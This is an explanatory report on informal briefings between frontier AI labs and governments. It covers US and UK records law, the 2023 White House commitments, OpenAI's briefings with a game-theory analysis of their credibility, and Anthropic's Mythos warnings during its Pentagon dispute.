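# Informal briefings and personal contacts between frontier AI labs and governments

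## What informal contact between AI labs and governments consists of

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House to discuss artificial intelligence. President Joe Biden joined them for part of the meeting. He told the executives that their companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe and secure before deploying them, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). The White House afterwards published a short summary of the topics, which does not show whether any of the four executives mentioned a model that their company had not yet released.

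Governments learn much of what they know about new AI models through informal contacts with frontier AI labs. These labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general-purpose models. An informal channel is any way a lab's knowledge reaches officials without a legal duty to report or a published procedure. Five such channels matter most.

### The five channels

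The simplest form of informal contact is a meeting or phone call between a lab's leaders and senior officials. The officials hear a claim with little evidence to support it. A chief executive can tell a cabinet secretary in five minutes that the next model finds software flaws better than most human experts do. The secretary can act on that claim the same day but can't test it during the conversation. The secretary can still judge how much the executive knows at first hand and what the company stands to gain if the government believes the claim.

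In a voluntary briefing, a lab tells officials what a model can do or what has happened with it, often with technical staff present and some supporting evidence. A live demonstration is persuasive but proves little, because the model does one task once, and the lab picked the task. Test results are better evidence if the lab also reports the number of attempts, the failures and the state of the safeguards during the test. In both cases, officials see only what the lab chose to show them. With pre-release access, government testers use the model themselves before the public can, and they can try things the lab did not think of.

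Some lab employees hold a security clearance, which is a government's decision that a person may see classified information. (The company needs a separate facility clearance before it can hold such information.) Governments can also share knowledge with labs through these employees. For example, an intelligence officer can explain which kind of attack a foreign state is preparing, and the lab can test its models for that. Some subjects can hardly be discussed any other way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 says that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context".

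Partnerships with national laboratories are the fourth channel. The US Department of Energy owns 17 of them, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, where scientists know from classified work what a weapon-builder would need to ask. When those scientists test a model, the government gets results from its own laboratories. The company may receive only a summary, because the questions can be secret.

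People also move between government posts and the companies those posts deal with, a pattern known as the revolving door. They bring unwritten knowledge, such as which of a lab's tests its own staff distrust, how rigorous the testing really was, and whom to call outside working hours. They still owe their old employer confidentiality and may still have friends there.

The value of these contacts to a government depends on their selectivity, reliability and durability. Selectivity concerns which officials, agencies and governments the lab tells, and which facts it chooses to tell them. Reliability concerns whether the information is true, complete and timely, and whether anyone can check it. Durability concerns whether the channel survives when the people in it leave, when the lab and government quarrel, or when a new government takes office. A channel can do well on one of these and badly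 on another. For example, two people who trust each other may talk promptly and candidly by phone for a year, but the channel ends when one of them resigns.

### How they differ from a legal duty and from a testing agreement

A legal reporting duty specifies what a company must report, to whom and by when, and sets a penalty for failing to report. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an authority. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office in Brussels. In the US, President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report very large training runs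 and the results of their safety tests to the federal government, but President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In the United States, knowingly lying to a federal official about something material can be a crime, even in a voluntary, informal conversation. But a company is generally not liable for leaving out something it had no duty to disclose. The law therefore gives officials very little protection against incomplete accounts, which are a more likely problem than false ones when a lab chooses which evidence to share.

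A signed testing agreement, like those OpenAI and Anthropic made with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, is more formal than a personal contact but less binding than a legal requirement. It sets out in writing what access the testers get and how they will protect the company's secrets, so the arrangement does not depend on a relationship with one official. The lab signs voluntarily, and no statute penalizes it for withdrawing.

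### Who receives the contacts in Washington

Six US offices matter most, and they do very different jobs:

- The White House chief of staff runs the president's staff and schedule, and so has a large say in what reaches the president. The chief of staff has no laboratory or testing team for checking a technical claim.
- The Treasury looks after the financial system, which includes working with banks on their cybersecurity. A model that is good at breaking into computers is its business because banks are an obvious target.
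- The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. CAISI tests models under agreements with the labs. Commerce set it up as a testing body and not as a regulator.
- The National Cyber Director, a post that Congress created in 2021, advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates the agencies' policies on it.
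- The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on science and technology, and helped to write the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025.
- The National Security Agency intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It has its own experts in breaking into computers, so it can judge a claim about a model's hacking skill, and it can do so in secret.

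A lab that wants its message to move quickly through government has reason to call the chief of staff. If it wants someone to check the message, CAISI or the National Security Agency would be a better contact. The lab usually chooses whom to contact, and an office it leaves out depends on colleagues elsewhere in government to pass the news on.

### What a private meeting leaves on paper

In the United States, the law on open meetings covers less informal contact than one might expect. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires agencies to announce advisory committees' meetings, open most of them to the public and keep minutes, but it applies only to groups that officials set up or use for collective advice. It does not cover a single chief executive giving his own view or a gathering that only exchanges facts. Even a long series of private meetings can fall outside it. Critics argued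 that industry executives had in effect sat on Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, but in 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the act did not cover the task force, because only federal officials had a vote or a veto on it.

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions and essential transactions, but gives officials wide discretion to decide that a conversation needs no note. Officials who do government business on a private messaging account have 20 days to copy the messages into an official system, which depends on their remembering and choosing to do so. The White House chief of staff is instead covered by the Presidential Records Act of 1978, under which the public cannot request presidential records until five years after the president leaves office. A president can restrict some categories for up to twelve years.

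Anyone can request emails, calendars and slides from agencies such as Commerce and the Treasury under the Freedom of Information Act. But agencies may withhold classified material, internal deliberations, and commercial information that a company gave them in confidence, and a lab's briefing on an unreleased model could easily contain all three. Visitor logs help a little when they are available. The Obama White House published its logs voluntarily, the first Trump White House stopped, and the Biden White House resumed. Companies' lobbying reports list the agencies they contacted and the issues, but not the officials or what was said.

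The United Kingdom is better at disclosing that a meeting took place. Departments publish regular lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, giving the date, the organisation and the purpose, usually in a few words. Under the Ministerial Code, the government's rulebook for ministers, a minister who ends up discussing official business without an official present should also pass anything significant back to the department. From the lists, a researcher can establish that a technology secretary met a lab in a given month, but not what the secretary learned. The lists cover ministers and the most senior civil servants. They leave out working-level staff, including those at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025). UK AISI is the government's testing body, and its staff deal directly with the labs' technical teams.

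Because so little is written down, much of the evidence about what labs told officials comes from reporters and their unnamed sources. Those sources are often people from the lab or government office involved, and they have an interest in how the story is told.

### The promise of 2023

The broadest American undertaking on the subject is a set of eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Biden administration announced them on 21 July 2023, eleven weeks after the meeting with Harris. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, found it notable that the announcement explicitly targeted frontier models. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model released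 by then.

In the second commitment of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies agree to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get round safeguards. The detailed terms are weaker. Each company will "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards, and the forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and threats. The companies will also engage closely with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate". The text doesn't specify which office a lab should tell, by when, or what findings would require it to do so. A company could join an industry body, tell officials nothing of substance, and still argue that it had met the commitment.

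*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) is the most thorough attempt to find out whether the companies told governments anything. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on about 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators.

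Wang and colleagues found evidence that two of 16 companies (12.5%), OpenAI and Anthropic, shared information with government. They required evidence that non-public information went to officials, so testimony to Congress, sales to agencies and enforcement investigations did not count. All 16 companies belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, but membership did not count either because the researchers found no evidence that companies gave it non-public information. The figure for sharing among companies was higher, at 56.3%, largely because of an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum.

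The 12.5% is the share of companies that outsiders could confirm had kept this part of the promise, not the share that told the government something. Outsiders could not check whether the other 14 of the 16 companies had kept it. The researchers left out press reports and leaks, and they accept that a company may have kept the commitment without publishing proof, or may lack the authority to reveal what it has shared with a government. An informal contact such as a private call to the White House would have scored zero unless the company had written about it. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the two positive scores with signed testing agreements that let the institute use their models directly. Those agreements are good evidence of access, but no evidence either way about briefings and phone calls.

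### How the labs word it now

The labs' safety frameworks, in which they explain how they manage severe risks, are newer and much longer than the 2023 commitments but hardly firmer about informing governments. In the passage on assessing a model's risks in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google writes, "Where appropriate, we may engage relevant external actors, including governments". Both "where appropriate" and "may" leave the decision to Google. Google DeepMind (2025) was more definite in a February 2025 post about an earlier version. If a model reached one of the framework's critical capability levels and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company would "aim to share information with appropriate government authorities" where doing so would help the development of safe AI.

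OpenAI openly distinguishes between reports the law requires and outreach it chooses to make. After an incident, its staff work out whether the law obliges them to report it, "or if any other type of external outreach is advisable". The company promises to gather the information and meet the legal deadline for reportable incidents, but it decides on any other outreach at its own discretion.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 2026, requires the company to share its periodic risk reports with its board, the trust that helps oversee the company, and, in some cases, outside reviewers. At least 200 employees must also receive an unredacted copy. The policy contains no promise to notify a government. The closest commitment is that Anthropic will identify the most worrying routes to novel chemical and biological weapons, draft recommendations for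 early detection and response, and share them "with policymakers". Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate documents, and officials can read the redacted risk reports it publishes. But a reader can't tell from the policy whether Anthropic would promptly contact US officials if it found something alarming.

This looseness is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", even for major decisions such as pausing development. The paper allows that such discretion may be sensible while the science is unsettled. But it also means that an official who hears nothing from a lab cannot tell whether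 the lab had nothing to report or decided that a call was not appropriate.

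## OpenAI's private briefings to US officials before 2026, and when such briefings can be believed

OpenAI was privately making claims about artificial intelligence to US officials years before 2026. Reporters have described three of these contacts in enough detail to compare what the company said or showed with what later came to light. Sam Altman spoke to intelligence officials about China in 2017, OpenAI staff demonstrated an unreleased model to national-security officials in summer 2024, and the company briefed politicians and officials in Washington in January 2025. OpenAI had something to gain each time, so officials had to decide how far to believe it. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, and their results help explain why some of these claims deserved more trust than others.

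### The claim about China in 2017

In 2017 Altman met US intelligence officials and told them that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in the *New Yorker* in April 2026. The phrase implied a huge, state-funded crash effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task a person can. Altman was seeking government funding for OpenAI, reportedly billions of dollars, according to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026). His only support for the claim about China was reportedly "I've heard things". Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme, and one official called the claim a "sales pitch".

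These officials were unusually well placed to check the claim with their own sources, because finding secret foreign programmes is part of an intelligence agency's job. Their failure to find the programme doesn't prove that none existed, but it leaves Altman's word as the only evidence for it. China did publish a national AI plan in July 2017, with the aim of leading the world in the field by 2030. A public industrial plan is very different from a secret crash programme, though someone who had only heard talk of it might have confused the two. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argues that Beijing puts long-term development ahead of any race to AGI, but it concerns the years since ChatGPT's release in 2022 and can't settle what Beijing was doing in 2017.

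The meeting is thinly documented. The account of it appeared about nine years later, in an article highly critical of Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos about him that OpenAI staff had compiled, among them Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both left to found competing companies. The memos are evidence of what his colleagues thought of him, but they don't independently confirm what he told intelligence officials. If Altman did make the pitch, it didn't make the government OpenAI's main backer. Microsoft took that role, starting with $1 billion in 2019.

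### The Strawberry demonstration in summer 2024

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI staff demonstrated a new technique, code-named Strawberry, to US national-security officials. The Information's *OpenAI Shows ‘Strawberry’ AI to the Feds* first reported this in August 2024, citing one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the meetings. The published accounts do not name an agency.

Strawberry was a way of getting a language model to work through complex problems, such as mathematics, that earlier chatbots often got wrong. According to a LessWrong summary of The Information's reporting (Soto, 2024), sources said it was slower and more expensive to run, but could solve complex problems at the first attempt without hallucinating (confidently making things up). OpenAI mainly wanted it to produce training data for a later model called Orion, and also hoped to put a smaller version into ChatGPT that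 autumn. It isn't clear how much of this the officials heard.

Much of the description soon proved accurate. OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model on 12 September 2024, and The Information's founder, Jessica Lessin, has identified o1 as Strawberry. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a hard American school mathematics exam, against 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. The model was also slower and more expensive, as described. It still made up facts, so "without hallucinations" was too strong. But that phrase came from a reporter's sources, and OpenAI may never have used it with officials.

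The release of o1 confirms that the technology was real, but the account of the meetings still depends on a single source. A source at OpenAI would have had a motive to mention them, because the company was about to launch the model and was in talks with investors, and interest from national-security officials makes a technology sound important.

McKay's *OpenAI Has Demonstrated "Strawberry" AI Capabilities to U.S. National Security Officials* linked the demonstration to OpenAI's promise to give the government early access to new models. But pre-release access is different from watching a demonstration, and it came later. The US AI Safety Institute announced its testing agreement with OpenAI on 29 August 2024, two days after The Information's report. In December it published the results of tests of o1 that it had run with its British counterpart before the full release. No public evidence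 shows that the summer meetings led to the agreement or the tests.

### The briefing of January 2025

A few days before Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, Altman spoke to him by phone for 25 minutes. Altman said the technology industry would achieve AGI during Trump's administration, according to three unnamed people familiar with the call (The Japan Times, 2025). The two men were preparing to announce Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in AI data centres, and Altman stood beside Trump at its launch on 21 January. A forecast of AGI by January 2029 was a good argument for building those data centres quickly, and nobody could check it at the time. Even in 2029, people may disagree about whether a particular system counts as AGI.

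Altman was more cautious in public than with the president-elect. On 20 January he wrote on X that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and he told his followers to cut their expectations by "100x" (Fortune, 2025). The public and private statements are compatible, since the private one concerned the next four years.

Expectations were high partly because of press coverage. On 19 January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had reported that a top company, possibly OpenAI, would within weeks announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents" for complex human tasks. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps by itself. The column's examples included building payment software from scratch. It also reported that Altman would give government officials a closed-door briefing on 30 January. The column relied on unnamed people in the government and the leading AI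 companies, and warned that investors have reasons to exaggerate small advances. Fortune called the story "rather breathless". OpenAI had publicly announced the briefing with an economic policy paper, according to The Decoder. No report shows that OpenAI promised officials "super-agents".

At the meeting, near Capitol Hill, Altman and OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, addressed members of Congress, their staff and representatives of the Trump administration. Policy experts and journalists also attended the demonstration, which was off the record. Axios reported the next day that OpenAI wanted to show how the country could benefit economically from AI and to make leaders less likely to be "caught off-guard". Altman also made a commercial case, arguing that the United States still needed expensive computing infrastructure to stay ahead, even though the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released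 a cheap model comparable to OpenAI's o1.

Axios' *AI+* (2025) described the event as the first time OpenAI had previewed new technology for US officials before a release. That conflicts with the report about Strawberry and the government's tests of o1. The claim is hard to defend as written, though Axios may have meant the first preview for a broad political audience, which would fit all the evidence.

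Weil mainly demonstrated Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. He asked it to brief an imaginary Senate staff member whose committee was about to question Albert Einstein, the nominee for energy secretary. The tool described Einstein's background and personality and proposed five questions for the hearing. Deccan Herald quotes Weil as saying that Deep Research could do tasks that "might take a person anywhere from 30 minutes to 30 days". The tool took between five and 30 minutes. The example suited the audience, but Einstein was an easy subject because so much reliable writing about him is online. The demonstration therefore gave little evidence of how the tool would handle a topic with few or contradictory sources.

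OpenAI released Deep Research to subscribers paying $200 a month on 2 February, three days after the briefing. The company acknowledged that the tool could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour and often failed to convey its own uncertainty. These are serious faults in a tool pitched to Senate staff, and it is unclear whether Weil mentioned them. Among outside testers, Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* judged the tool a remarkable step forward that still made mistakes. (The columnist disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.) Axios also found it useful but limited, and noted that Google had released a similarly named product in December. Oren Cass, an economist at the conservative think tank American Compass, had watched the briefing and called it a "wholly unimpressive preview" of things other labs seemed to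 have shown already.

Weil's narrow claim was accurate, because the tool did produce useful reports with citations in minutes. His figure of up to 30 days of human work had much weaker support, since one report on Einstein couldn't establish it. Both the tool and Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI had released a week before the briefing, were far from the worker-replacing agents in the advance publicity. Axios observed that at Operator's launch, OpenAI demonstrated only tasks that were already easy without AI, such as booking dinner and ordering groceries.

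OpenAI evidently thought the approach worked. In July 2025 it announced its first Washington office, with a showroom where policymakers could get training and sometimes early previews. *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the company as saying "our technology is our best advocate". A preview there can be informative, but it is also advocacy, and officials need some way to discount it accordingly.

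### How much an interested speaker can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, offers a precise way to think about how much to discount such briefings. It models a speaker who knows something and a listener who must act on it. The speaker gives up nothing by talking, and the listener can't check what the speaker says. A phone call from a chief executive to a cabinet secretary comes close to this.

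Suppose the true state is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how powerful and dangerous a new model is, and every value is equally likely before anyone speaks. The lab knows the number and sends the official a message. The official then chooses a response on the same scale, from ignoring the model at 0 to treating it as a national emergency at 1. The official wants the response to equal the true state, while the lab wants it to equal the true state plus b. If b is 0.1 and the true state is 0.4, the lab wants a response of 0.5. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the response and the one it wanted, and both sides know b.

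If b is positive, the lab gains from alarm or awe, perhaps because it wants public money or a bigger role in national security. If b is negative, the lab fears restriction and wants officials to worry less than they should.

If b isn't zero, the lab won't report the exact truth. If the official took every number at face value, a lab with b = 0.1 and a true state of 0.4 would report 0.5. The official, who knows b, would start subtracting 0.1 from every report. The lab would then report 0.6, and soon the official could learn nothing from the numbers.

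Rough messages can still be credible. With b = 0.1 the lab can send two, "low" and "high", divided at 0.3. After "low" the official knows the state is between 0 and 0.3 and responds with the midpoint, 0.15. After "high" the midpoint is 0.65. A lab whose true state is exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it is indifferent between the messages. The lab has no reason to lie, because it prefers to say "low" when the state is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above.

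With b = -0.1, the line between "low" and "high" moves to 0.7. "Low" then covers 0 to 0.7, and the official responds with 0.35, while "high" covers 0.7 to 1, and the official responds with 0.85. The same warning should therefore move an official more when it comes from a lab that dreads regulation than from one that profits from alarm. The reverse is true of reassurance, so a lab that usually benefits from excitement gives officials quite precise information when it tells them that its new model is nothing special.

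The lab can send only a limited number of credible messages. For a positive b, each band of states must be 4b wider than the band below it, or the lab would want to lie when the state is near the boundary between them. Over N bands this extra width adds up to 2N(N-1)b, which must fit inside a scale of length 1. The most messages the lab can credibly send is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N-1)|b| is below 1. At b = 0.1 the maximum is two, because two messages give 0.4 and three give 1.2.

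| Lab's bias (b) | Most credible messages | Dividing lines | Official's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| -0.1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more, either sign | 1 | none | 0.29 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. Once |b| reaches 0.25, the lab can't credibly send even two different messages. The official then learns nothing from the lab and should respond with 0.5 whatever it says. These figures describe the most informative conversation possible at each b. If the official has decided to ignore the lab, the lab has no reason to choose its words carefully, so the official may learn nothing even when b is small.

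Altman's reported 2017 claim about a Chinese project is near the bottom of the table. He was using it to ask for billions of dollars, so he had a reason to make it whether or not the project existed. The officials were right to give it little weight and look for the project themselves. His prediction to Trump about AGI is similar, except that Trump had no agency that could check it.

A biased lab suffers from this too. At b = 0.1, its own average squared loss is about 0.04, because the official often responds badly to vague messages. If the lab could commit in advance to revealing the exact state, it would give up the chance to exaggerate, but its loss would fall to 0.01 because the official would understand it. A lab therefore has a selfish reason to accept government testing, or at least to bring evidence that officials can check.

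### Facts a lab can hide but not fake

Separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom suggest that officials should do much better with checkable evidence. Suppose a lab fears restriction and has a test result between 0 and 100, where 100 is the most dangerous. It can show the result or keep quiet, but it can't forge one. If the official assumes that a silent lab has an average result of 50, every lab with a lower result will publish it to look safer. The silent labs then have results between 50 and 100, so the official's estimate for them rises to 75. Labs with results below 75 now want to publish as well. This continues until only a lab with the worst possible result has no reason to publish, so the official can treat silence as a sign of a very dangerous result.

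This happens only if the official knows that the lab has a result. Ronald Dye pointed out in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that a listener often can't tell whether a silent speaker is hiding something or doesn't know. Suppose only half of labs have run the test, and the official can't tell which half. A lab with a bad result can then pass for one that never tested. In the same example, labs publish results up to about 59 and conceal anything higher. Roughly two in five of the labs that ran the test, those with the most worrying results, stay quiet. The official can't assume the worst about a silent lab, because about 70% of silent labs have nothing to report.

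Labs conceal less when the official is surer that a result exists. If 90% of labs have run the test, those labs conceal only results above 76, and if 99% have, they conceal only results above 91. An official can therefore learn a good deal by establishing which tests a lab has run, before asking for the results. The labs' safety frameworks are loosely worded, so officials face Dye's problem of not knowing whether a silent lab has no result or is concealing one.

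The demonstrations of 2024 and 2025 included some evidence of this kind. Officials who watched Strawberry solve a problem or Deep Research write a report knew that the system could do so at least once, which was more evidence than the intelligence officials had in 2017. But to judge how reliable Deep Research was, the audience would have needed to know how many other requests Weil's team had tried and how many of the citations were wrong. If an official asks for those numbers, refusing to answer looks bad for the company, because it can hardly claim that it never tested a product it has just demonstrated.

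### Why a second speaker helps

Officials can also check a lab's briefing by listening to someone with different interests. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001) analyses a decision-maker who hears from two well-informed experts in turn. Hearing both is always better than hearing one if they want to push the decision in opposite directions, but the second adds nothing if both want to push it the same way. Agreement between two labs that both fear regulation may therefore sound like independent confirmation while adding little. A competitor, a customer or a cloud provider may be more useful, as when Amazon called officials about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

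The second speaker needn't be impartial. A competitor may want to damage the lab, but an official who knows this can allow for it. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that when interested parties are sufficiently opposed and can prove what they say, each has a reason to reveal facts the other would rather hide. The official may then reach the right decision without knowing which questions to ask. A second speaker can also ease Dye's problem by revealing that a test exists. But few people outside the lab know enough about an unreleased model to fill this role. Krishna and Morgan assume that both experts know the truth, whereas a competitor usually can't learn it until the model is released.

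A second audience can also discourage exaggeration. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a speaker whom neither of two listeners could believe in private can sometimes be credible to both at once, if an exaggeration that pleases one would hurt the speaker with the other. Altman's public advice to cut expectations went to customers who would soon try the products and could be disappointed, whereas his private forecast to Trump carried no such risk. The journalists at the January briefing gave OpenAI some reason not to exaggerate, though less than if the demonstration had been on the record.

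### Where real briefings depart from the models

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the official knows exactly how biased the lab is, but real officials have to guess. The bias can also run in two directions, because a lab may want the Pentagon to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is safe. These competing aims can make some statements easier to believe. *Comparative Cheap Talk* (2007), by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, showed that a speaker can often credibly rank several issues even when its claims about each one separately would carry no information. A lab that tells officials to worry more about hacking than about biological weapons raises one concern while lowering the other, so it has less to gain from giving a false ranking.

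The lab may also be mistaken. In the models, the lab knows the true state, but a company with a new system often hasn't finished finding out what the system can do. Excited staff can mislead officials without meaning to, and an official who correctly allows for the company's interests may still overlook the possibility that the company is wrong.

Crawford and Sobel's model also covers only a single conversation, while labs and governments deal with each other repeatedly. A lab that hopes to brief the same officials next year will lose some of their trust if they catch it exaggerating, so a claim they can quickly check is more believable than the model implies. Weil, for example, knew that his audience could buy Deep Research within days. But in Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the listener doesn't know whether the speaker is a friend or an enemy, and an enemy has reason to build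 trust by telling the truth for a while, then use that trust for one large deception when the stakes are high. A lab's record of accurate product demonstrations is therefore only limited evidence that it is telling the truth about a claim on which hundreds of billions of dollars depend.

Penalties for lying also help. Navin Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009), found that when lying has a downside for speakers, they still inflate their claims, but listeners can learn more by allowing for the inflation. The American law against lying to federal officials is most useful against false statements about specific facts, such as test results. It offers much less protection against a vague rumour ("I've heard things") or a prediction (AGI within four years), because a prosecutor would have to prove that the speaker didn't believe it, which is very hard.

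Reputation also depends on people remembering earlier claims. If the *New Yorker*'s account is right, some intelligence officials had decided long before 2025 that Altman's claim about China was a sales pitch. The politicians and officials who listened to him in January 2025 may never have heard of that judgment, since the story didn't become public until April 2026.

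## Anthropic's briefings on Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

In March 2026 Anthropic was suing the US government, arguing that the Pentagon had no grounds to call it a security risk. At the same time, it was privately warning officials elsewhere in the government that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, made large cyberattacks much more likely. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Given the lawsuit, those officials had good reason to wonder what Anthropic wanted from them.

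### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted a contract that permitted all lawful uses. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) explains that the Pentagon feared Anthropic, because of its views on AI safety, might cut off the model at any time. Anthropic replied that it can't control a model once it is running in a classified setting.

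The talks failed, and on 27 February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Trump also ordered every agency to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a "supply chain risk", which no defense secretary had done to an American company before. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and forbade contractors to use them in Pentagon work.

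Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring cases in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's order to all agencies. Anthropic filed a petition in Washington on 9 March, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). On 8 April, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos, the appeals court there refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. So during the April meetings, the company could not take new Pentagon contracts but could work with the rest of the government.

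The two courts later reached opposite results. On 27 August Lin set aside one designation because the statute behind it covers sabotage by an "adversary", and Anthropic had only enforced its contract terms in good faith. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she also found that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

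On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words beside it, such as "sabotage", and that the majority had let the government blacklist any contractor whose lawful terms it disliked.

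Seventeen former national security officials backed Anthropic's request for a rehearing. In their October brief, they pointed out that Hegseth had announced the decision four days before he made the formal finding (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one.

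### What officials heard before 7 April

The first public sign of the briefings was an Axios column on 29 March, nine days before the release. It reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. The column cited unnamed "top AI and government officials".

The warnings may have started earlier. On 10 April, Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had alerted officials "at least a month ago", or by about 10 March, a week after Hegseth's designation. But Fortune credited this to Axios, whose column was only 12 days old and gave no starting date. The evidence firmly supports a lead of nine days, and a month is possible.

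Even during those nine days, the main point was public to anyone who read the news on 29 March. Fortune had obtained an unpublished Anthropic blog post, and the Axios column quoted its claim that Mythos was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". If officials had a real head start on the public, it came from a briefing before 29 March, and nobody has published a date for one.

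About a week before the release of Mythos Preview, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives by phone about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. According to CNBC, as relayed in Varghese's *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), the call included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman, the heads of Alphabet and Microsoft, and two cybersecurity chief executives. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* adds Elon Musk. The reports don't show whether Amodei described Mythos, and he had reason to be discreet with so many competitors on the call. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* puts the call after the release, so either Vance held two calls or one account has the date wrong.

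On 7 April Anthropic announced the model but did not release it to the public. It gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders find and fix flaws in important software before attackers have similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations.

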